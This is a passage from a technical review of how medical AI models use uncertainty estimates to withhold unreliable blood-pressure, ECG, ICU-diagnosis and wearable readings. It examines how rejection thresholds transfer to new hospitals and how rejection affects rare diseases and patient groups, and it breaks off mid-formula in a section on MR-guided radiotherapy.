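Suppose a clinic rejects estimates with a standard deviation above 12 mmHg. On VitalDB, the single network's average error was 1.17 times its average uncertainty. If the same ratio held for every estimate, those just below the threshold would be wrong by about 14.1 mmHg on average. On PPGBP the ratio was 1.54, so estimates with the same uncertainty would be wrong by about 18.4 mmHg on average. To keep this error at 14.1 mmHg, the clinic would have to lower the threshold to 9.2 mmHg, and it would need its own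 reference measurements to know that.

With the ensemble, estimates at the 12 mmHg threshold would be wrong by 12.8 mmHg on VitalDB, 12.0 mmHg on PPGBP and 15.1 mmHg on Sensors. The threshold would transfer to PPGBP but be too lenient for Sensors.

Even when a threshold accepts too many bad estimates, the model may still rank estimates well, giving higher uncertainty to those with larger errors. If this holds at the new site, the clinic could lower the average error by rejecting, say, the most uncertain fifth of estimates, though the rest could still be worse than at the original hospital.

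Uncertainty can also fail to rank the estimates by error. The average pressure in Sensors is 134 mmHg, 19 mmHg higher than in VitalDB. A network that pulls its estimates towards the VitalDB average will be most wrong about patients with the highest pressures, and it may not assign those estimates high uncertainty. Moulaeifard and colleagues judged the uncertainties only by the Winkler score, which rates intervals, and drew no risk-coverage curves. How well the networks rank estimates within each outside dataset is therefore untested, although anyone could draw the curves from the public data and code.

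Recalibration on the 45 VitalDB patients set aside for it also improved the intervals at the new sites. On PPGBP, conformal prediction lowered the Winkler score for 95% intervals from 192.67 to 150.14 mmHg for the single network and from 130.67 to 110.39 mmHg for the ensemble. The ensemble's score was still much worse than the 76.23 mmHg it reached on VitalDB after the same correction. Such rescaling also cannot correct a poor ranking of measurements by uncertainty.

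A correction learned at one site can even do harm at another. Moulaeifard and colleagues also trained an ensemble whose members predicted no variance, so its uncertainty came only from their disagreement. On VitalDB, its average uncertainty was 3.02 mmHg and its average error was 12.18 mmHg, so temperature scaling fitted there enlarged the uncertainties. On PPGBP, the members already disagreed by 25.20 mmHg before the correction. The published scores imply that the correction multiplied this by 5.7, which gave 95% intervals of about ±287 mmHg. With any sensible threshold, such a device would show no readings, which is safer than showing wrong pressures but makes the device useless.

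### ECGs from other hospitals

In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence on rejecting ECGs at new sites. They trained networks on Chinese recordings to recognise nine labels, including normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. One recording can have several labels. They then tested the networks on 687 other recordings from the same source, 4,301 from Georgia in the United States, and the German PTB-XL collection.

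Their strongest method used an ensemble of 15 networks and measured uncertainty as the variance of their probabilities. They set the threshold to reject 15% of the training recordings and used the same threshold everywhere. The last row of the table is an approximation derived from the other published figures.

| | Same source | Georgia | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings rejected | 21% | 39% | 32% |
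| F1 score without rejection | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| F1 score of accepted recordings | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 58% | 66% | 55% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 20% | 26% |

Ranking by uncertainty still worked fairly well on recordings from new sources. The uncertainty threshold rejected wrong answers more often than right ones by 46 percentage points at the original source, 42 in Georgia and 38 in PTB-XL.

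Rejecting uncertain recordings gave less protection against errors on data from new sources. An accepted answer was about twice as likely to be wrong in Georgia as at the original source, and more than twice as likely in PTB-XL. Even with 39% of the Georgia recordings withheld, the ensemble had a slightly lower F1 score on the rest than it had on all recordings from the original source. A hospital that used the original threshold and relied on the published accuracy would underestimate how often accepted answers are wrong.

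Some of the errors may come from the labels. PTB-XL originally had separate labels for the rhythm and the overall finding, but a later relabelling merged normal sinus rhythm with a normal ECG, so a patient with a diseased heart and a regular rhythm could count as "normal". The ensemble's F1 score on the full collection was only 0.559. Barandas and colleagues therefore kept a subset with matching definitions, which produced the figures in the table. A model's uncertainty cannot reflect another hospital's labelling habits, so no rejection rule could have removed that part of the error.

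They also compared how closely each uncertainty measure matched the oracle's ranking. The largest probability ranked errors best at the original source, while measures of epistemic uncertainty did better at the new sites. All the measures fell further short of the oracle at the new sites, but the area used to measure this gap tends to grow with the error rate, so some of the decline would have appeared even if the measures had ranked errors equally well.

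### Diseases missing from the training data

A new disease is harder to handle than a new hospital, because the model has no correct label to give. Barandas and colleagues collected 2,214 PTB-XL recordings with myocardial infarction and 1,553 with hypertrophy (here including enlarged atria), none of which had any of the nine labels. With the same threshold, the ensemble rejected 63% of the infarction recordings and 67% of the hypertrophy recordings, and accepted the remaining third or so.

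Part of that rejection is probably unrelated to the diseases, because these recordings came from the German dataset PTB-XL, where the ensemble also rejected 32% of recordings with familiar labels. The unfamiliar diseases therefore roughly doubled the rejection rate, although they would seem to have tripled it if compared with the Chinese recordings, of which the ensemble rejected 21%. The AUROCs may also partly reflect differences between the datasets, because Barandas and colleagues compared German recordings of unseen diseases with Chinese recordings of familiar ones.

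Even with that help, the best AUROC was 0.794 for each disease, in both cases from an ensemble. A single network reached 0.767 for infarction and 0.716 for hypertrophy. With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information scored 0.450 for infarction, worse than chance. Two general-purpose outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The signal filters that Ibrahim and colleagues tried on held-out diseases also did poorly, so the difficulty is not limited to uncertainty methods. An ECG with an old infarction can be a clean recording of a regular rhythm, so little in it may look unusual.

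Changing the form of a network's output can help it handle unseen diseases. In *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems*, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) gave their network a separate yes-or-no output for each of ten heart rhythms. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among the rhythms it was trained on, so it always ranks one of them as most likely, even when the true rhythm is something else. With separate outputs, the network can answer no to all ten, which indicates to the clinician that the rhythm is neither normal nor one of the known disorders. The paper illustrates this with a rhythm produced by a pacemaker, which was not in the training data. In another recording, which contained both atrial fibrillation and pacing, the network detected the fibrillation despite the unfamiliar beats.

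Elul and colleagues also ran the network repeatedly with dropout to obtain a standard deviation for each output, but they set the decision thresholds by limiting false positives. When they allowed a false-positive rate of at most 1% on a validation set, the rate on the test set was 1% or less for all ten rhythms. Although two of the test databases came from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the researchers drew the validation set from the same databases as the test set. The result is good evidence that a threshold holds at the sites whose labelled recordings were used to set it, but it does not show that a threshold set at one site holds at another.

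### Which methods held up

Ensembles have a fairly consistent advantage in these two comparisons, but not in every study. Rahman and colleagues compared 11 methods for detecting atrial fibrillation, training on long ECG recordings from one collection and testing on another, with 23 patients. Every method was less accurate on the second collection. Specificity, the share of segments without atrial fibrillation that a method classifies correctly, fell from 0.93 or higher to between 0.58 and 0.76.

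The packed ensemble, which fits several small networks into one, was the best method on the original collection, with a specificity of 0.994. On the new collection its specificity was 0.581, the lowest of all the methods. A 24-hour recording contains 8,640 ten-second segments, so false alarms in a person without atrial fibrillation would rise from about 50 to about 3,600. The packed ensemble also withstood added white noise better than the others, so robustness to noise did not predict robustness to new patients and equipment. A plain network with no uncertainty method had a specificity of 0.752 on the new collection, higher than all but one of the 11 methods.

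The next table gives expected calibration errors for the methods that both ECG studies tested. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network and samples new weights from that curve.

| Method | Barandas: same source | Barandas: Georgia | Barandas: PTB-XL | Rahman: same source | Rahman: new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.230 | 0.159 |
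| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.089 | 0.152 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.141 |

Barandas and colleagues found that ensembles and dropout kept their calibration at new hospitals, while the single network's calibration error more than doubled. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the calibration error of ensembles and dropout rose by about half and ended close to the single network's. The results may differ because Rahman and colleagues used four networks or dropout passes, while Barandas and colleagues used 15. Rahman and colleagues found that larger ensembles hardly improved accuracy, but they checked this only on the original collection and for two other kinds of ensemble. They singled out the snapshot ensemble, which averages versions of one network saved during training, as the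 best-calibrated method on the new source. Its calibration error rose only from 0.061 to 0.081.

Variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, has an even more mixed record. It was among the weakest methods on Rahman and colleagues' new source. But according to Barandas and colleagues' summary, *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Vranken and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on 526,656 ECGs, and the two best were a form of variational inference and an ensemble whose members had an extra output for uncertainty. Both did well in ranking and calibration, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of ECG.

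Vranken and colleagues also found that cardiologists agreed less about ECGs for which the network's uncertainty was high (p < 0.001). This supports sending uncertain ECGs to an expert, but such ECGs may simply be ambiguous. The study is weaker evidence about new sites because, according to Barandas and colleagues, it tested unfamiliar classes but did not test a model on data from an outside source.

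Rahman and colleagues' results on rejection have a similar gap, because they cover only the original collection, whose test set came from about a tenth of its 84 patients. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 improved the F1 score there, but the packed ensemble had few errors to reject. On the new source, the ensemble raised false alarms in 42% of the segments without atrial fibrillation, and it is unknown how many of them rejection would have caught.

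The case for a deep ensemble is reasonable but limited. On PPGBP, its blood-pressure error was 2.5 mmHg lower than a single network's, and its uncertainty estimates were much more realistic. On the new ECG sources, its calibration error was lower than a single network's by 0.070 to 0.087 in one study and by 0.018 in the other. The chosen ensemble still needs to be tested at the new site.

### The rejection rate as a warning

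Barandas and colleagues are more hopeful, and take a rise in the rejection rate as a sign that the data have shifted and the model needs retraining. In their results, the rate rose from 21% at the original source to 39% and 32% at the new ones. A hospital can count rejections without reference measurements, so this warning would take almost no extra work.

The hospital could also notice within days or weeks that something had changed, even though the threshold was letting too many errors through. If the true rejection rate were 21%, the rate observed in 200 recordings from different patients would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An observed rate of 32% would be almost four standard deviations too high.

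The rejection rate is a poor guide to how serious the change is, though. The ensemble rejected more recordings in Georgia than in PTB-XL but made fewer errors there. Similarly, the blood-pressure ensemble was most uncertain on PPGBP but had its largest error on UCI. On BCG its uncertainty rose by 9% but its error by only 3%, so a higher rejection rate would have been close to a false alarm.

A more serious objection is that the warning depends on the uncertainty, which rose less than the error. Suppose that the blood-pressure uncertainties at each site are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, and that the threshold rejects 20% of estimates on VitalDB. Given the average uncertainties that Moulaeifard and colleagues report, the ensemble's rejection rate would rise to 56% on Sensors, which would be easy to notice. The single network's would rise to only 28%, which a nurse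 might attribute to a restless group of patients, even though the average error had risen by almost half.

A new disease can go unnoticed if it is rare. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a disease new to the model, and the system rejects 65% of their recordings instead of the usual 21%, the overall rejection rate rises by less than one percentage point. The hospital would need more than 8,000 recordings before that rise exceeded two standard deviations. In the meantime, about a third of those patients would receive an answer from a model that cannot identify their disease.

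Elul and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar recordings more directly. They trained an additional classifier to recognise which database a recording came from, and used its output to decide whether the recording resembled the training data. At the setting they chose, this method rejected 95% of recordings from unfamiliar databases, but also 60% of those from familiar ones. If a tenth of a hospital's recordings came from unfamiliar equipment, it would reject 64% of all recordings, and 85% of the rejected ones would come from familiar equipment.

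The losses also differed greatly between heart rhythms. In the simulated screening trial, the stricter settings left 59% of the segments with atrial fibrillation for analysis, but only 146 of the 5,787 segments with ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The paper reports that the system exceeded its limit on false positives without the indicator. The indicator therefore did catch harmful shifts, but it rejected so many segments that few hospitals could accept it in routine use.

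Once a hospital knows that its data have shifted, it can also use the rejected recordings to retrain the model. Barandas and colleagues added the most uncertain recordings from a new source to the training data, with their correct labels, in steps of 400. The ensemble improved faster than with randomly chosen recordings, and after about 2,000 it performed about as well on the new source as on the original one. Accuracy on the Chinese recordings did not fall. But experts would have to label those 2,000 ECGs, which would seldom include a disease that the model confidently mistakes for a normal rhythm.

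## Results by diagnosis and patient group

A model can give wrong answers with low uncertainty even for a disease in its training data, if few of the training patients had it. Rejecting uncertain answers may then raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy among the remaining answers for patients with that disease. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and the system withholds the 100 most uncertain answers.

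| | All answers | Withheld | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, correctly cleared | 920 | 55 | 865 |
| Healthy, false alarm | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Ill, detected | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Ill, missed | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients detected) | 40% | | 20% |

Accuracy rises because most of the patients in the average are healthy. Sensitivity halves because the model is more uncertain about the cases of disease it detects than about those it misses. The system also withholds 40% of the answers for ill patients but only 8% for healthy ones.

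Whether rejection leaves the ill patients worse off depends on what happens after an answer is withheld. If a specialist reads all 100 withheld recordings correctly, the hospital finds 26 ill patients instead of 20. If nobody follows up on those recordings, it finds six. Rejection does not help the 24 patients who received a confident wrong answer.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) looked for this problem in intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Their models gave a separate probability for each of 25 conditions, from stroke to high blood pressure. One model used measurements over time from the patient's electronic record, another used a chest X-ray, and three more (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two sources in different ways. The training set held 7,841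 cases, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

The main score was the AUROC for the diagnosis, the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability than a patient without it. To test rejection, the researchers withheld the highest-entropy predictions at a range of thresholds, recomputed the AUROC at each, and took the area under the resulting curve. This "selective AUROC" is effectively the average AUROC over those thresholds, so it should exceed the ordinary AUROC if rejection helps. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions.

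| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Expected calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |

All five models scored worse with rejection than without it. MedFuse had a low calibration error and the best score without rejection, so the standard results would not have shown a hospital that rejection made it worse.

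Results differ widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. The next table gives MedFuse's results for nine conditions and adds the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the frequency of the condition.

| Condition | Share of training cases | AUROC | Selective AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUPRC |
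|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders of blood fats | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 | 0.599 | 0.668 |
| Acute kidney failure | 32% | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.589 | 0.634 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.645 | 0.738 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.554 | 0.413 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.198 |
| Conduction disorders | 11% | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.609 | 0.648 |
| Heart attack | 9% | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.209 | 0.083 |
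| Stroke | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 7% | 0.665 | 0.606 | 0.128 | 0.072 |

Without rejection, stroke had the highest AUROC of all 25 conditions, but with rejection its AUROC was not far above chance (0.5). How common a condition was largely explains whether rejection helped. Rejection raised MedFuse's AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of the training cases, but for only one of the other 16, conduction disorders. This may be because a pacemaker is easy to see on a chest X-ray, which lets the model identify the condition with high confidence.

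Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence about patients who have a rare condition. They computed the calibration error separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, it averaged 49.2 percentage points among patients with the condition and 8.9 among those without. The ordinary calibration error, which doesn't separate the two groups, was only 2.1 points. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger calibration error among affected patients also had lower selective scores.

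### How a calibrated model can fail the same test

The low scores are weaker evidence of miscalibration than Lechuga López and colleagues suggest. Even a well-calibrated model can have large calibration errors within each class, which also applies to the figures Bench and colleagues reported for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation. Upper respiratory disease had a frequency of 6.3% in the training data. A model that gave every patient that probability would have a calibration error of 93.7 percentage points among affected patients and 6.3 among the others. MedFuse's errors for this condition are 92.1 and 5.5, with an overall error of 0.7. The within-class errors mostly reflect the condition's rarity and how little information the model had about it.

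A fall in selective AUROC can also occur when rejection works as intended. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Predicted probability of disease | Patients | Ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 |

No probability exceeds 0.5, so the system classifies every patient as healthy and is wrong for 70 of them, or 7%. Entropy is highest in the first group. Withholding the predictions for those 100 patients lowers the error rate to 30 in 900, or 3.3%, and sends the patients most likely to be ill to a doctor. But the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.61 because the patients who were easiest to distinguish from the rest have been removed. The AUPRC also tends to fall, since the disease is rarer among the remaining patients.

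For a rare condition, rejecting by entropy mostly withholds answers for patients who may well have it. This is useful if a doctor reviews those cases, but harmful if the hospital treats the remaining answers as safe, because in this example every ill patient who gets an answer gets the wrong one.

### Giving rare conditions more weight

The main remedy Lechuga López and colleagues tested was to weight errors on patients with a rare condition more heavily during training. With this weighting, MedFuse's average selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, above its ordinary AUROC of 0.742, and its selective AUPRC rose from 0.396 to 0.532. But the gains varied greatly between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. Results for shock improved clearly, while the curve for stroke barely changed shape.

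Temperature scaling, which does not change the order of yes-or-no predictions, left the selective AUROC at 0.705. Group-aware priors, which are meant to make training more robust to differences between subgroups, raised it to 0.729.

The three-group example shows how weighting can help without improving the model's ranking of patients. If each ill patient counts 13 times in training, the predicted probabilities become about 0.90, 0.41 and 0.21. The middle group is now the most uncertain, and withholding 100 of its patients raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.81. The system also detects 40 ill patients, up from none. But it raises 60 false alarms, and 9.4% of the answers it shows are wrong, compared with 3.3% under the original probabilities.

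Weighting also worsened MedFuse's overall Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a patient with the condition, 0 for one without). The score rose from 0.135 to 0.197 overall; it fell from 0.496 to 0.215 among patients with a condition but rose from 0.063 to 0.195 among the others. For gastrointestinal bleeding, the overall score rose from 0.065 to 0.211, whereas predicting 7% for every patient would score about 0.066. The weighted probabilities may be useful for choosing which patients to reject, but a doctor should not read them as a patient's actual risk.

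All these results come from one hospital's past records, and the inputs were not raw sensor signals. A smaller study of wrist recordings found the same kind of high-confidence errors.

### Confident misses of atrial fibrillation

In *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, published in April 2026, Ciaran Bench added Gaussian noise to 25-second PPG recordings and trained a generative network to remove it. A separate classifier, trained on the recordings without added noise, was then used to detect atrial fibrillation in the denoised signals. Bench used the entropy of the classifier's output to judge whether each denoised signal was fit for use. The test set had 15,377 recordings from people not in the training data.

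| Recordings | Area under the ROC curve | Sensitivity at 80% specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| With added noise | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Denoised | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Denoised, least uncertain 75% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Withholding a quarter of the denoised recordings restored performance to about its level on the original recordings. Healthy people accounted for only part of the gain, since at the same specificity the classifier detected 70% of the remaining atrial fibrillation instead of 56%. Entropy values before and after denoising had a correlation of only 0.68, which suggests that the entropy reflected changes made by the generative network as well as the state of the noisy signal.

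In the bin with the lowest entropy, the classifier missed every recording with atrial fibrillation. It did so for the original, noisy and denoised recordings, so neither the noise nor the denoising can be the cause.

Even a calibrated classifier could produce this result if it were never very sure that atrial fibrillation was present. The lowest-entropy bin would then contain only "no atrial fibrillation" answers, so any recording with the arrhythmia in that bin would be an error. Such misses may be rare, since the result is an error rate without the number of recordings behind it. But an entropy threshold would withhold these answers last, so it cannot catch them at any reasonable coverage.

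### Why rejection can widen gaps

People with a rare disease are one example of a group for which a model is often wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out what rejection does to such groups in general. They define the margin *m* of an answer as the model's confidence if the answer is right, and as minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, a group's accuracy among the answers shown is

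accuracy = P(m ≥ τ) / (P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ))

They proved that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% before rejection, and falls steadily if it is lower. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in the first group and on −0.25 in the second. Without rejection, the model is right 84% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. A threshold of 1 changes these figures to 96% and 32%.

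Average accuracy rose as coverage fell in all five datasets, which included photographs, texts and X-rays. But in one set of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. In a language task, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

The medical task was to detect fluid around the lung in a dataset of 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead and miss the fluid in patients without one. Hospitals most need to find these patients because they may be undiagnosed and untreated. As the network rejected more predictions as uncertain, its accuracy for patients with fluid but no tube sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

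Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real systems did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst group, so they rejected errors less effectively in that group than in the others. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the network's own probabilities.

They trained the model to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, instead of the average loss, so that it would perform more evenly across groups before any rejection. Rejection then improved accuracy in every group, though small gaps between groups remained on the X-rays. The method requires knowing each training patient's group, and a hospital may not have recorded the relevant detail, such as whether an X-ray shows a tube.

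Changing the rejection rule can also change who gets rejected. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this on predictions of income. Rejecting by uncertainty improved performance, but the false-negative rates of white men and black women differed by 0.4. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair cut the largest difference between groups to 0.2, with a slightly smaller gain in performance.

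A model can also reject too many measurements from a scarce group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) gives direct evidence that scarcity raises uncertainty. Cutting the training examples of one type of blood cell from 2,673 to 587 made that type the most uncertain relative to the others, with all three methods tested. Whether a model rejects cases from a rare category or makes confident errors on them probably depends on how closely the category resembles a common one. The model may give high uncertainty for a strange-looking heartbeat but confidently classify a subtle infarction as normal.

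### Skin tone, age and heart rhythm

Research on wearables provides some evidence about which people get blank readings. Melanin absorbs part of the green light that most of these devices use, so darker skin may weaken the PPG signal. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) used an instrument to measure the skin colour of 28 healthy adults, ten of whom had dark skin. The participants then cycled while wearing three heart-rate devices and a chest strap as the reference.

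| Device | Missing data from participants with dark skin | Outliers from participants with dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 50% | 61% |
| Garmin vivosmart 5 | 33% | 56% |
| SlateSafety BAND V2 | 85% | 62% |

Participants with dark skin made up 36% of the group, so an equal share would be 36% in every cell. Missing data per person were about ten times as frequent among them as among the other participants for the SlateSafety band, and outliers were two to three times as frequent for all three devices. The figures for missing data exclude sessions that failed to record.

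Skin colour predicted heart-rate error only for the SlateSafety band, where the effect was small, about one beat per minute. However, Mulholland and colleagues removed outliers before this analysis, and most of those came from participants with dark skin. The analysis therefore understates the difference in the readings people would have seen. The outliers were only 1 to 3% of the data, and with ten people a few bad sessions could account for much of the imbalance. It is also unclear whether the devices withheld the missing readings by design or lost them.

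An earlier comparison, *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, found no steady trend in error with skin tone. At rest, the average error was largest for the darkest of six skin types, at 10.6 beats per minute, and smallest for the second darkest, at 8.6. Charlton and colleagues offer a possible reason for such mixed results. The signal-to-noise ratio in darker skin was the same or lower when they adjusted for the amount of light reaching the detector, but the same or higher when they let the light level vary. A device that brightens its light for darker skin might therefore avoid much of the problem. However, only 24 of the 643 people in the part of the study with full skin colour data had either of the two darkest types.

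In the same study, both the signal-to-noise ratio and the similarity of each pulse to the person's average pulse unexpectedly rose with age. A filter based on either measure would therefore tend to reject more recordings from younger people, at least at rest. There is less evidence on differences between men and women.

The risk of unequal rejection is clearer for people with an arrhythmia. Their pulses vary in timing and shape, so a filter that compares each pulse with an average one may reject signs of the disease as noise. Elul and colleagues' check for unfamiliar ECGs showed a similar bias at stricter settings, discarding nearly all segments with ventricular tachycardia.

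A test that reports only the error of the displayed readings cannot distinguish a patient group that gets few readings from one that gets wrong readings. This requires both coverage (the share of readings displayed) and selective risk (the error among displayed readings) for each group.

### A separate limit for each diagnosis

Instead of limiting the average error, a developer can set a limit for every diagnosis. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, do this with a separate threshold for each category. The system lists every diagnosis *k* whose predicted probability is at least its threshold tₖ. If the list has one entry, the system shows it, and if it has several, the system rejects the case and passes the list to an expert. The software chooses the thresholds on a validation set by minimising

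share rejected + 10,000 × Σ (excess risk of diagnosis k)²

The risk for diagnosis *k* is the share of wrong answers among patients who have diagnosis *k* and get a single answer. The excess is how far this risk is above its limit, or zero if it is below. An excess of one percentage point adds 1 to the total, as much as rejecting every case, so meeting the limits takes priority over coverage.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on ECGs, chest X-rays and two sets of sleep recordings. They set the error limit for each category at 15% for ECGs and 10% for the other data. The table gives the average excess risk in percentage points. "Overall limit" means one threshold chosen to keep the average error below the same limit. The conformal method limits how often the list omits the true diagnosis, whether or not the system then rejects the case.

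| Data | Overall limit | Conformal sets | Class limits, one shared threshold | Class limits, separate thresholds (SCRIB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.60 | 4.23 | 8.79 | 1.78 |
| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.90 | 7.21 | 16.32 | 0.89 |
| ECG | 46.23 | 21.58 | 7.71 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-ray | 5.67 | 6.43 | 13.69 | 3.71 |

Separate thresholds came closest to the limits on every dataset, although the advantage on the X-rays was not statistically significant. They matter most for categories such as N1, a light stage of sleep that classifiers often mistake for another. With an overall limit of 5%, the average error was on target, but the errors on N1 were very high. The main results come from random splits of the recordings, so parts of one person's night could be used both to set the thresholds and to test them.

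The lists may be useful to the expert who takes over. A neurologist gave the lists for 50 sleep recordings an average rating of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for lists made with one shared threshold.

Separate thresholds need not reduce coverage if the aim is still a low average error. When Lin and colleagues used them for that purpose, the area under the accuracy curve for ECGs was 0.826, compared with 0.770 for a single threshold. For X-rays, the two approaches gave about the same area. Protecting a difficult diagnosis does reduce coverage. The study's main results do not include rejection rates under class limits, but the overall limit alone rejected more than 90% of the ECGs.

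In the three-group example, suppose the system lists "ill" when the probability of illness is at least 0.04 and "healthy" when the probability of being healthy is at least 0.80. It then answers "ill" for the first group and "healthy" for the third, but the drawback is that it gives no answer for the second.

| | Rejecting by entropy | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong among ill patients with an answer | 100% | 20% |
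| Wrong among healthy patients with an answer | 0% | 11% |
| Wrong among all answers | 3.3% | 11.7% |

Protecting the ill patients reduces coverage by a third and more than triples the overall error rate. Even then, the risk for ill patients is 20%, twice a 10% limit. No choice of thresholds would bring both groups within that limit unless the system withheld nearly all measurements, so meeting it at a useful coverage would require a better model.

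Class limits apply only to patients who get an answer, so a system can meet the limit for a rare disease by withholding answers for almost everyone who has it. Preventing this also requires a minimum coverage for each diagnosis.

Rare diagnoses also leave little data for setting a limit. The X-ray collection had 34 images of COVID-19 outside the training data, and half of them were used to choose the thresholds. Even if a system answered correctly for all 17 of those patients, its true risk could plausibly be as high as 16%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10%, the system would have to answer for at least 29 patients with the disease and make no errors.

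## Thresholds, devices in use and the clinician's response

A risk-coverage curve covers every possible threshold, but a device in use needs a single one. Chow's rule gives that threshold if someone can quantify the harm of errors and of rejected measurements. De Jong and colleagues observe that the choice is usually arbitrary in practice. A better basis is the error rate or rejection rate that developers will tolerate, or the uncertainties in the training data.

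To limit the error rate, the developer takes recordings with reference measurements and finds the highest uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted recordings within the limit. The limit then holds approximately for similar patients. If the model is wrong on 10 of 200 accepted recordings, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The developer should also check the limit on new recordings, because the threshold will look better than it is on the recordings used to choose it. The limit stops holding when the relation between uncertainty and error changes, as it often does at a new hospital.

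Setting the threshold at a percentile of the uncertainties, as Denis and colleagues do, limits how many readings are rejected but does not guarantee a limit on errors in the readings shown. This becomes risky if the software keeps adjusting the threshold to reject a constant share of readings. Suppose 10% of a ward's recordings are unusable and the monitor withholds exactly those. If the patients become restless and 25% of recordings are unusable, a monitor that still withholds 10% will show 90 readings out of 100, and at least 15 of them will come from unusable signals.

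Setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the training uncertainties avoids that problem, because the system can reject more recordings when signals get worse. This limits how often the system rejects recordings like those it was trained on, but again doesn't limit the error in the estimates it accepts. Models tend to be more certain about their training data than about new data, so the rejection rate in use can be higher than planned. Barandas and colleagues found this even with data from the original source.

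### Pausing a radiation beam

Tumours in the abdomen move as the patient breathes, so radiotherapists usually treat a larger area with a lower dose. An MR-linac, which combines an MRI scanner with a radiation machine, could instead follow the tumour. *Gaussian Processes for real-time 3D motion and uncertainty estimation during MR-guided radiotherapy* (Huttinga, Bruijnen and colleagues, 2022) estimates three-dimensional motion from three quick MRI measurements at a time, up to 69 times a second. An undetected error could send radiation into healthy organs, so the researchers added a rule to reject uncertain estimates. The machine could then pause the beam when an estimate is rejected.

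Their model is a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from its values at similar inputs. The software trains it for each patient on three minutes of free breathing, condensed into 20 phases of the breathing cycle. For a new measurement x, the predicted variance is

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

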